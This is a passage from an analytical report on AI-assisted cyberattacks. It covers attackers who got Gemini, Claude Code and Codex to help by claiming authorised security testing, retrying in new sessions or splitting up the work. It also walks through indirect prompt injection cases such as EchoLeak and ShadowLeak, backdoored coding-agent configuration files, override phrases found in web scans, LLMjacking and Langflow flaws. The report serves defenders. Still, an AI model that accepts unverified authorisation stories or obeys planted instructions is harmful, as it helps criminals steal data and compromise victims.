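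| Attacker and date | False story | Model or product | Industries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked attackers, published November 2025 | Security contest | Gemini | Not named | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| MuddyWater, published November 2025 | Student project or research paper | Gemini | Not named | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| UNC2814, published May 2026 | Expert's audit | Gemini | Not named; looked for flaws in routers and file-transfer software | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
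| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 | Defensive testing by a security firm | Claude Code | Technology, finance, chemicals, government | Anthropic |
| Lone attacker in Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026 | Bug-bounty work | Claude Code; GPT-4.1 for data analysis | Government | Gambit Security |
| Aur0ra, April to May 2026 | Simulation | Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, insurance, aviation safety | Gambit Security, Satter |
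| Suspected ransomware operator, June 2026 | Authorised testing | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Energy, finance, food, manufacturing, IT, property, distribution | Gambit Security |

### How far to trust these cases

The contest case is the best evidence that a false story can get a model to help after it has refused. Gemini declined, the attackers added the story in the same exchange, and Gemini helped.

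The ransomware cases are harder to interpret because the hackers both started a new session and stressed their claim to have permission. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a new session alone might sometimes have been enough to get help. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the requests in new sessions, with and without that claim.

Some attackers seem to need no false story. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, whose operator used Claude to troubleshoot and refine its code. Investigators documented no jailbreak, and much of the work probably looked like ordinary programming.

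The published cases also probably under-represent careful attackers. Every operation in Check Point's digest came to light because the attackers made a mistake or a model's provider noticed it, and none through the victims' own defences.

Three of the cases in the table come from one young company, Gambit. But Reuters and CloudSEK examined the Aur0ra material themselves, and Anthropic's bans support the account of the Mexican case. Help Net Security's report on the June case relies on Gambit alone.

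A bigger gap is that the published cases rarely include failed attempts. If Claude refuses a would-be extortionist and he gives up, there is no stolen data and usually no article. Suppose 100 attackers try the testing story and it works for five. The public might read about two or three of the five and none of the other 95. The published cases therefore show that the story can work across several models and many industries, but not how often it does.

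Developers could fill part of this gap from their logs, but they mostly publish striking cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases are not typical misuse. It includes one outright refusal, in a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. The user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user fell back on a version with anonymous sources. Claude also objected to a milder request from the same user, to score radio staff on political criteria, but he relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

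### Why the story keeps working

The simplest reason is that honest security workers ask for the same things, so the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it comes from a criminal. Google says the requests in its contest case would have been harmless from a real contestant. The espionage group mostly used standard open-source tools that penetration testers use every day.

A model also has few ways to test the claim. Claude's request for proof in the Mexican case was sensible, but a user can type a fake contract into a chat as easily as a fake job title. A model usually can't check the claim independently, as a human consultant could by phoning the client's head office.

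An agent sees more than a chatbot because it works inside the target's systems, but a false story can still work if it gives an innocent explanation for the evidence of an attack. In the June case, Claude noticed that it was dealing with a live business. But penetration testers often work on live systems, so this was no longer very suspicious once the operator claimed to have permission.

Attackers can also try again in a new session. Unless the product carries information over, the model has no record of refusing the same request five minutes earlier, so the attacker can adjust the story and retry. Even repeating the same story improves the odds of getting help at least once. If a model refused a request nine times out of ten, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are probably not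 independent, but a refusal is a weak deterrent when trying again takes only a minute.

Attackers can also get around a model's judgement by splitting up the work so that the model doesn't see its overall purpose. A burglar could similarly ask one person about a building's opening hours, another about its locks and a third about its alarm, and each might answer in good faith. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' software kept track of the whole operation while Claude's agents saw individual jobs.

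Attackers can also split the work between different companies' models. Check Point Research describes a phishing service, EvilTokens, that used Meta's open Llama models to draft fraudulent emails and an OpenAI model only to translate stolen ones. The translation requests would have looked fairly innocent to OpenAI.

EvilTokens also has a built-in false story, which tells the Llama models that they are working for an authorised security team. One person wrote it, and every criminal who buys the service benefits from it without ever seeing the text. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, similarly contains a fixed prompt that gives Gemini a harmless-sounding role before asking it how to operate the victim's phone.

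Attackers don't need to copy each other to tell the same story. Claiming to have permission is an obvious lie for a hacker, and many have probably thought of it independently. For example, the operators of Zerofot, a scheme for harvesting passwords and keys, told OpenAI's Codex a story about an authorised contest. Copying does help with the rest of the operation. Anthropic reports that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download software that automates much of the process.

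### What developers can do about it

Developers usually respond to a case by using what they learned to train the model and its classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests. Google says it did this after the contest case, and Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the espionage campaign. This should make the known versions of the story less effective. But the more strongly a developer trains a model not to accept claims of authorisation, the more often it will refuse real testers, who need the help to find security holes before criminals do.

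Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber work. That is encouraging, but attackers may have preferred models with fewer safeguards or gone undetected.

Another approach is to check people's identities outside the conversation. In a "trusted access" programme, a developer vets security professionals and gives them access to models or abilities that it withholds from other users. Access then doesn't depend on an unverified claim made in the conversation. This seems to be the most direct answer to a false claim of authority, but vetting can confirm that someone works for a security firm without confirming that a particular hospital has agreed to a test. Attackers also have a reason to steal vetted accounts.

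Some criminal groups have already targeted AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes to reach restricted models, according to Anthropic. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

Identity checks also burden honest people. A large security firm can fill in the forms, but a student, a hobbyist or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them and may be left with a model that refuses to help.

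Account-level monitoring deals with forgotten refusals. A provider can compare sessions and notice that a user who was refused at noon came back five minutes later claiming authorisation. It can also recognise that separate requests are parts of one job. Sustained activity eventually exposed the espionage campaign. But some of the harm may be done by the time a pattern is clear, and Anthropic needed ten days to map the campaign's full extent.

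False alarms are a problem too, because attackers are rare. Imagine a provider with 100,000 accounts that do security work, of which 100 belong to attackers. A monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 999 honest users. If the provider banned every flagged account, more than nine in ten of the bans would be mistakes. If it investigated them instead, its staff would have to read many honest users' conversations.

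Bans are less effective when attackers can easily replace their accounts, as they often can. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that register new accounts, use up their free trials and move on. Other attackers use stolen keys, so their activity appears under an honest customer's name. Anthropic investigated a French-speaking hacktivist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic. Blocking one of these keys also cuts off the customer, while the hacker can switch to another.

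## How do planted instructions take over AI assistants, and how often does it happen?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page or a file that somebody else's assistant reads. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the model directly, as they would to tell it a false story. The user is honest and may never learn that anything went wrong.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

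Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak that material to a stranger. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June under the name EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The attack works like this:

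1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant passages, including the attacker's email, and puts them into the same sequence of tokens as the question.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and picks out confidential material from other things it can read.
4. Copilot puts that material into a web address on the attacker's server. When a program requests the address, the attacker receives the material.

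Step 4 works because a web address can carry data. When someone searches a shop's website for shoes, the word "shoes" often appears in the address of the results page. An address can hold a line from a confidential memo in the same way, and whoever runs the server can read it in the log. In some attacks of this kind, the user must click a link. Others, including this one, need no click because software can request an address automatically, as a browser does when it loads a page's images.

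Aim Labs called this the first "zero-click" vulnerability in AI, though Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot fetched the email during a session that the user had started. Because companies buy Copilot for their staff to use, this requirement offers them little protection.

Microsoft already had defences against this, including a classifier that looked for planted instructions and a safeguard that removed links. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack chained several tricks to get past both. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

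### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the Copilot exploit as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this kind of theft if it combines:

- text that an attacker can write
- access to private data
- a channel through which data can leave.

The theft works only if the assistant reads the attacker's text, has access to private data, and can send that data out. The attacker's text supplies the instruction to steal, and if the assistant can't send the data out, it stays in a chat with its owner. Willison wrote in June 2025 that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products.

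A later example involved ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with visually hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data, which would send it to the attacker.

ShadowLeak would have been harder to notice than the Copilot exploit because the request came from the research agent's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, after a report in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

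Google's Gemini assistant for Workspace, its suite of office programs, meets at least two of the conditions by design, because people want it to read messages from outside and use their private files when it answers. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that an attacker may be able to influence the assistant even without any direct input from the user. Removing either condition would remove much of the product's value, so the best place for a hard limit is usually the assistant's ability to send data out. For example, the software could refuse to request any address outside the company.

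Limiting outgoing data does not prevent other kinds of injection. Even if the CV-scoring assistant described earlier cannot send data anywhere, a hidden instruction could still get it to recommend a bad candidate. The three conditions test only for vulnerability to data theft.

### Coding agents that run what they find in a folder

A coding agent typically meets all three conditions. It reads code that strangers wrote, it can open the developer's files, and it has an internet connection. Many coding agents also load configuration files from the project folder when they start.

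Claude Code's settings file can contain "hooks", commands that the program runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams are supposed to store this file in the repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code, so that everyone gets the same set-up. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that anyone who can change the repository can plant a command that runs for everyone who starts Claude Code in it, so an attacker doesn't need a software flaw.

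In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected North Korean group, which it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had done this. The group broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

The hackers began by creating fake recruiter profiles on job sites, with visibly AI-generated pictures, and luring their targets to fake meeting pages. These pages displayed a false message about a technical problem with the meeting, along with instructions to run a "diagnostic" script. The script gave the hackers initial access, and they then moved on to the company's internal repositories.

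There the hackers altered the Claude Code settings file. The next time a developer started Claude Code in that project, it downloaded SOMBERMEME, a backdoor that lets the hackers return. Google did not say which kind of hook they used. The hackers also created GitHub access tokens (keys for reaching code on GitHub) and named them after Microsoft Copilot, which helped the hackers avoid notice, according to the Hindustan Times.

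This attack exploited a weakness in the product around the model, so strictly speaking it isn't prompt injection. Claude Code ran the command because it was in the settings file. No model had to be fooled, so even one that could resist every planted instruction would have made no difference. As in the Copilot exploit, the product gave a stranger's text the authority of a trusted person.

Other configuration files contain prompts. Cursor, for instance, has a folder of rules that guide its model, and an instruction planted there is a true prompt injection. A developer who reviews only the project's commands could miss it.

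A worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud used these files before MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE did. By May 2026, it was using them to stay on infected computers. It spread through packages of shared code, and SANS Internet Storm Center describes a wave on 19 May with 639 malicious versions of 323 packages. The worm altered the user's own Claude Code settings and a task file for VS Code, a popular code editor.

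A related worm, Hades, spread through configuration files. According to *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), it used one stolen GitHub token to add files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim could change. A developer who opened one of those repositories could set off a program that stole passwords and keys, even if the developer installed nothing.

On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds, a few hours after attackers had planted such files, according to the security firm StepSecurity. Fogel writes that the worm reached all 73, but StepSecurity's figure is the number of repositories that an automated sweep shut down, and some of those may not have been infected.

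Products differ in how easy they make this. In April and May 2026, another suspected North Korean group sent more than 250 emails to people at nearly 100 companies, in industries from education and finance to telecommunications. SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake ‘coding assignments’ to steal crypto* reports that the emails offered jobs and linked to a repository with a "coding assignment". A task file in it ran malware when the applicant opened the folder. VS Code asked for approval first, while Cursor showed no such prompt. (An applicant who wants the job might well click "approve", but at least there is a moment in which to wonder.)

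These attacks count as reuse because they all exploit programs that run or obey whatever they find in a project folder. It's unclear how much the groups learned from one another. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that in September, Google's analysts expected other criminals to imitate a group that had hidden files in coding assistants' folders, partly because its malware was freely available. Attackers could use code editor extensions in a similar way. Google warns that these extensions often have broad access to files and passwords, so an attacker who hijacks a publisher's account can reach everyone who trusts that publisher.

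The practical remedy takes fairly little effort. Cornelißen advises companies to review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code, and to make a named person responsible for approving them.

### Google's search of the web

No one seems to have published a figure for how often planted instructions take over assistants in real use. The closest available figure is Google's April 2026 count of planted instructions on web pages.

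Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It looked for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or variations on "ignore your instructions". Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then had Gemini judge whether the text seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

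Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages or more recommendations for their business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, including one who tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading.

Google classed planted instructions as malicious if they tried to steal data or destroy it. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it shows was a site owner's experiment. The attempts to destroy data included commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks like those researchers had published in 2025.

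Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages or their share of all pages, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If one snapshot had 2 billion pages and a later one 3 billion, the count would rise by 50% even if the web had not changed.

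The method is also better at finding crude attacks than clever ones. An attacker with even basic knowledge of the subject will avoid the phrase "ignore your instructions", and the scan would miss the attack. Common Crawl also contains very little social media and no private email, which was the route for both the Copilot exploit and ShadowLeak. The absence of sophisticated campaigns in the scan is therefore only modest evidence that they are rare.

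Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions a report by the security firm Forcepoint, published the same week, that also found real examples. It seems clear that people are planting instructions on the web. But an instruction on a page can do harm only if an assistant reads it, follows it and has the means to do damage, and the scan didn't measure any of these.

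### First with experts, twelfth in the records

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main security risks for products built on language models:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
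9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help run the list, also checked whether the risks that worry experts are the ones that appear in public records. Their paper, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, is the most detailed attempt to do this, though they call it exploratory and it is not an official OWASP release.

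For the expert ranking, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. For the other ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 received a usable label. Of those, 6,297 came from the software flaw lists CVE, GHSA and OSV, and 342 came from AIAAIC, the collection of AI incidents and controversies.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or to none. One person then checked 1,200 records by hand to measure how often the labels were right. A statistical model used these measurements to estimate the true number of cases of each risk.

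The two rankings differed most on five risks. The brackets give the range that contains 90% of the plausible ranks.

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false information in what an assistant remembers) | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
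| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt injection's rank is very uncertain, with a range of 4 to 18 on a list of 20, but it is unlikely to be first.

Lambros and Wilson measured the overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If two people each sort 100 emails into two equal piles, urgent and not urgent, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 60, they have 10 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 10/50, or 0.20. Kappa ranges from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and is negative when agreement is worse than chance.

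The two rankings also have a kappa of 0.20, weighted so that small differences in rank count less than large ones. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the experts and the records may agree moderately well or no better than chance.

The published list isn't enough to settle the question, because the experts' votes counted three times as much as the records. Prompt injection would have stayed near the top unless its result in the records was very poor.

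### Correcting the labels

The statistical model has to account for two kinds of labelling error, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of records with a given label that are labelled correctly, and recall is the share of true cases that received the label. A classifier that labels only the most obvious injections might have a precision of 99% and a recall of 10%.

The simplest correction uses both:

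estimated true cases = labelled cases × precision ÷ recall

The category "vector and embedding weaknesses", which covers attacks on the way some products store text for searching, had a precision of just 13%. If 100 records have this label, 13 of them are real. The classifier has also missed some real cases, so the 13 must be divided by recall:

| Labelled cases | Precision | Recall | Estimated true cases |
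|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 13 |
| 100 | 13% | 50% | 26 |
| 100 | 13% | 13% | 100 |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 260 |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 186 |

(The recall figures here are only examples.) The estimate is higher than the original count only when recall is lower than precision.

Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because so many of their labels are wrong. This is backwards, since wrong labels are a reason to lower the count and only missed cases are a reason to raise it. The model may still apply both corrections properly, but a reader who relied on the explanation would misunderstand the results.

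The prompt injection label had a precision of 93%, so cases wrongly given that label can't have inflated the count by much. Missed cases could still have made the count much too low, and the treatment of other risks could have distorted prompt injection's rank.

The AIAAIC records are a particular worry because nobody checked their precision, and for 16 of the 20 risks nobody measured recall in them directly. The model started from an assumed precision averaging 50% and, for those 16 risks, an assumed recall of about 1%. With those averages, the formula turns each labelled case into about 50 estimated cases (0.5 ÷ 0.01). The full model uses ranges rather than single numbers, so its actual multiplier will differ. But if misinformation is one of the 16, its second place could be due in large part to the assumed recall, and every risk that moves up the ranking this way pushes others down.

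The human check has problems too. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with their consensus on about 900 records (75%). After seeing their answers, he made a final decision that differed from the consensus on 553, so he switched to the consensus on at least roughly 350. He may have found the models' answers better than his own, or he may have deferred to them on records that were hard to classify. A second reviewer working independently would help show which.

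It's also unclear how the analysis treated irrelevant records. Lambros and Wilson report that the models' consensus classified 2,394 records as outside all 20 risks, but they later say that the base classifier never uses that category, even though about 38% of the hand-checked records belong in it.

To test whether the choice of classifier affected the result, four other models relabelled the evaluation records, and none did better than the original classifier. This supports the ranking based on records, but only to the extent that one reviewer's answers are correct. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the expert ranking is robust, because that ranking comes from a survey of 29 people and doesn't depend on which model labels the records.

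### Four explanations for the gap

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records because defences mostly work, so few attacks succeed and become public. This may be true, but their data can't show it because about 95% of the records come from lists of software flaws, which include flaws that nobody has exploited. The Copilot exploit, for example, has a CVE identifier but no known victims.

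The evidence on defences is mixed. The Copilot exploit got past two of them, and Gavish says one can't "solve" indirect injection and move on. Perhaps assistants have come to little harm so far because few capable attackers have tried. The results of Google's scan fit this explanation at least as well as they fit strong defences.

Successful attacks may also go unpublished, which is quite plausible for data theft because the owner still has the data and nothing stops working. After an attack like ShadowLeak, a company might find no sign of the theft on its own systems. Nobody knows how many such cases exist.

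The best-supported explanation is that lists of software flaws are a poor place to look for prompt injection. These lists rarely cover a model's general behaviour, and their format suits programs that users install and update. Copilot, however, runs on Microsoft's servers, so its customers had nothing to install. Its record in GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, has only a dash where the affected version should be.

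Some of the missing injections may also be in the data under another label. The official records describe the Copilot flaw as an information disclosure vulnerability because that was its result, although the cause was prompt injection. A classifier that has to choose one label could reasonably pick "sensitive information disclosure", which is near the top of both rankings. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge a similar confusion with "hidden context exposure", since an attacker may expose a model's hidden instructions to write a better injection.

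Finally, the experts may overrate the threat. They are a small group, they probably read the same striking demonstrations, and prompt injection was already at the top of the previous list. But they were scoring importance, not frequency, and a rare threat can matter more than a common one if it does more damage. The experts could be right to put prompt injection first even if it is fairly uncommon, as the records suggest.

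The lists are unsuitable, which could explain a low rank by itself, so ranking twelfth is weak evidence against the experts and no evidence for them. The other explanations may all be partly true.

### Telling the explanations apart

A provider could use its own logs to estimate how often attackers plant instructions and how often its assistant follows them. Suppose Microsoft took a random sample of a million sessions in which Copilot read text from outside the customer's company, and investigators checked for planted instructions and how Copilot responded. If they found 2,000 malicious instructions and Copilot had followed three, the defences would be working. If they found only five instructions, attacks would be rare and the defences largely untested. If Copilot had followed 400 of the 2,000 and none of those cases had become public, public records would be missing most of the problem.

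The investigators would need a good way to recognise planted instructions, since the ones that get past a filter are also the ones that a similar filter would miss in the logs. Companies could get round this by putting fake confidential documents in some mailboxes, each with a web address that nobody has an honest reason to visit. A visit to that address would reveal a leak whatever the wording of the attack. (It would catch only thieves who took the bait and followed the address, so it would give a minimum.)

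A provider could show how poorly lists of software flaws cover injection by publishing how many injection flaws it fixed in a year and how many of those received a CVE identifier. If it had fixed 60 and only three had identifiers, that gap would largely explain why injection ranks low in the records.

It is even easier to test the experts' judgement. Researchers could ask them separately how often they think prompt injection causes harm and how bad the harm is when it does, then compare their answers about frequency with the logs.

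Researchers could investigate the labelling question without any company's cooperation, because Lambros and Wilson have published all 1,200 hand-checked records with the reviewer's decisions. Two new reviewers could label each record by both cause and result, then count how many prompt injections fall under "information disclosure".

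## Which weaknesses in the software and accounts around a model keep being exploited?

Many "AI attacks" exploit the software and accounts around a model without tricking the model itself, which responds as it would to any paying customer. The attacker may steal the key to somebody's AI account, find a server that its owner left open to the internet, use an old flaw in the software, or slip malicious code into a package that AI developers download.

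Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core security of the most capable models. They were going after the things around the models instead, such as software libraries, connectors to other services, and add-on "skills" for agents. (The false stories described earlier didn't need a breakthrough.)

Attacks on the software and accounts around a model belong in a record of repeated exploitation because the same software flaw can often be exploited at one company after another, and because a stolen account lets an attacker try false stories on the model under an honest customer's name. They should be recorded separately from attacks on the model itself because a company can cancel a stolen key in a minute or install a corrected version of a program, but it has no equivalent fix for a model's tendency to accept false claims.

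Suppose a database records 100 attacks in one year, of which 40 fooled a model and 60 used stolen keys. The next year it records 200, of which 20 fooled a model and 180 used stolen keys. AI attacks would have doubled, and many readers would conclude that models had become easier to fool, even though the number of attacks that fooled a model had halved.

### LLMjacking

A program that uses a hosted model sends an API key with each request. The key works like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner even when a thief uses it, as in LLMjacking.

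The security firm Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. In its original case, the attacker got in through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. The attacker then stole cloud credentials and had a script that could check them against ten AI services. Sysdig estimated this kind of theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

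By 2026, the thefts had grown larger and the thieves had begun to specialise. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) summarises what Google and Mandiant, its incident response business, found in that year's cases. A typical operation goes roughly like this:

1. The thief gets a credential. Some groups collect keys that developers have accidentally published on GitHub, but most often the thief has a stolen cloud credential, which opens much more than the AI service.
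2. The thief tests it. One group sent requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.
3. The thief switches on AI services. In several cases the victim had them turned off, so nobody was expecting a bill.
4. The thief digs in by creating extra accounts. One posed as an internal tool for reducing bills.
5. The thief uses the access or passes it to an "LLM Mixer", a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers.

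A Mixer called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, running up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim. That is a little under $2 a call, so a subscriber's $60 would pay for about 30 calls at the normal price. Google concludes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, which seems right. The service has announced several outages on Telegram, probably caused by victims noticing the theft and cancelling their keys.

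Mandiant's cases were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and the largest bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. These were the worst cases, and a provider may later reduce the charges.

A separate case from the security firm CrowdStrike makes the speed believable. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, by Shivam, reports that in May 2026 an attacker with a stolen cloud key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed the requests. Many of them seemed to come from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike also describes "cost harvesting", in which the attacker runs up the bill to hurt the victim.

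Illicit sellers of model access compete on price and guarantees. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, so the buyer loses only a little time.

### Keys by the thousand

The Zerofot scheme, whose operator told OpenAI's Codex that the work was for an authorised contest, shows that the theft requires little skill. Its main tool searched the internet for files that people had left open by accident, downloaded them, looked for anything resembling a key and tried each one with the service it belonged to. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, it collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials, or about 60 a day, from 1,742 computers, according to Help Net Security.

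These included credentials for AI services such as Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as for Amazon's cloud, GitHub and ordinary servers.

Google found a larger collection on an exposed server running a system called "Recon". Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, again including keys for both cloud and AI services. The two totals aren't comparable, because Zerofot's includes only credentials that worked, while Recon's may include some that were untested or no longer worked. Adding them could also count the same credentials twice, since two thieves can find the same open file.

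Mandiant investigated another attacker who took over an organisation's cloud and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign from there to steal other organisations' credentials. The campaign took less than six hours and stole thousands of credentials. The traffic came from the first victim's internet addresses, so it looked legitimate to the other organisations.

Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, stole keys through a flaw in React, which programmers use to build websites. A researcher reported the flaw, called React2Shell, in November 2025, and patches were available from December. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) found that the operation had scanned millions of targets for the flaw. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reported that one of the operation's storage areas received more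 than 30,000 differently named ".env" files, in which programs often keep their keys, between 10 and 21 April 2026. Credentials for AI providers were the largest category stolen.

A list of AI vulnerabilities would probably leave out React2Shell because React is not AI software, but more companies may have lost their AI keys through React2Shell than through most of the flaws on the list.

### What counts as an AI flaw

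The most detailed breakdown of AI-related CVEs comes from TrendAI, part of the security firm Trend Micro. For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check and classify the matches. They found 6,086 flaws in AI systems disclosed from 2018 to 2025.

| Subcategory | CVEs | Share of the 6,086 | High or critical severity |
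|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graphics and AI hardware, including drivers | 3,127 | 51.4% | 18.0% |
| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| Language model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | 45.1% |
| AI model security (mainly software that serves models) | 876 | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | 27.0% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | 46.5% |
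| MCP servers, which connect models to tools | 102 | 1.7% | 38.2% |

The shares add up to about 135% because one flaw can have several labels. The 6,086 flaws have 8,204 labels. For example, a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, could count under both language model tools and model security. Adding the rows for language model tools, agents and MCP servers gives 1,708, but that sum may count some flaws more than once. The true number could be as low as 1,243, if every flaw in the two smaller groups also had the larger group's label.

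About half of the flaws concern graphics hardware and its drivers because the category is very broad. It covers Nvidia's drivers, its CUDA programming libraries, its software for sharing a graphics chip between users, and its DGX computers. This is low-level code written for speed, in which a small mistake can let a program write to memory it shouldn't touch. Such flaws were the largest group from 2018 to 2020, before most companies had language models. Games and video editors also use many of these drivers, so a flaw counted as an "AI vulnerability" may be on a computer that has never run a model.

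Most hardware flaws are also less serious. Applying the severity percentages gives about 563 high or critical flaws in hardware and 561 in language model tools, although hardware has two and a half times as many flaws overall. (Nearly half of the 6,086 have no severity score, so both figures are probably too low.)

The most common types of flaw are also found in ordinary websites. The most frequent is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another visitor's browser. None of the ten most frequent types involves using prompts to manipulate a model, but only 664 of the flaws had a recorded type, and CVE rarely covers a model's behaviour.

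The CVE list includes flaws that nobody has exploited, so it can't show which flaws attackers are using. Girnus and colleagues conclude from a shift towards application flaws in the list that attackers are following AI into production, but supporting that conclusion would require records of exploitation.

### Langflow, again and again

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence that attackers are using them. Federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. By late August 2026, the catalogue included six flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Langflow projects often contain keys for AI models, databases and cloud services, so even a single Langflow server is a valuable target.

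Five Langflow flaws show how the dates fit together. The last of them was not yet in CISA's catalogue.

| Flaw | Disclosure and fix | Added to CISA's catalogue | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Disclosed 7 April 2025; fixed in version 1.3.0 | 5 May 2025 | By May 2025; reported again in November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Disclosed 17 March 2026; fixed in version 1.9.0 | 25 March 2026 | Within 20 hours of disclosure; again in June 2026 |
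| CVE-2026-55255 | Fixed in version 1.9.2 | 7 July 2026 | From 25 June 2026 |
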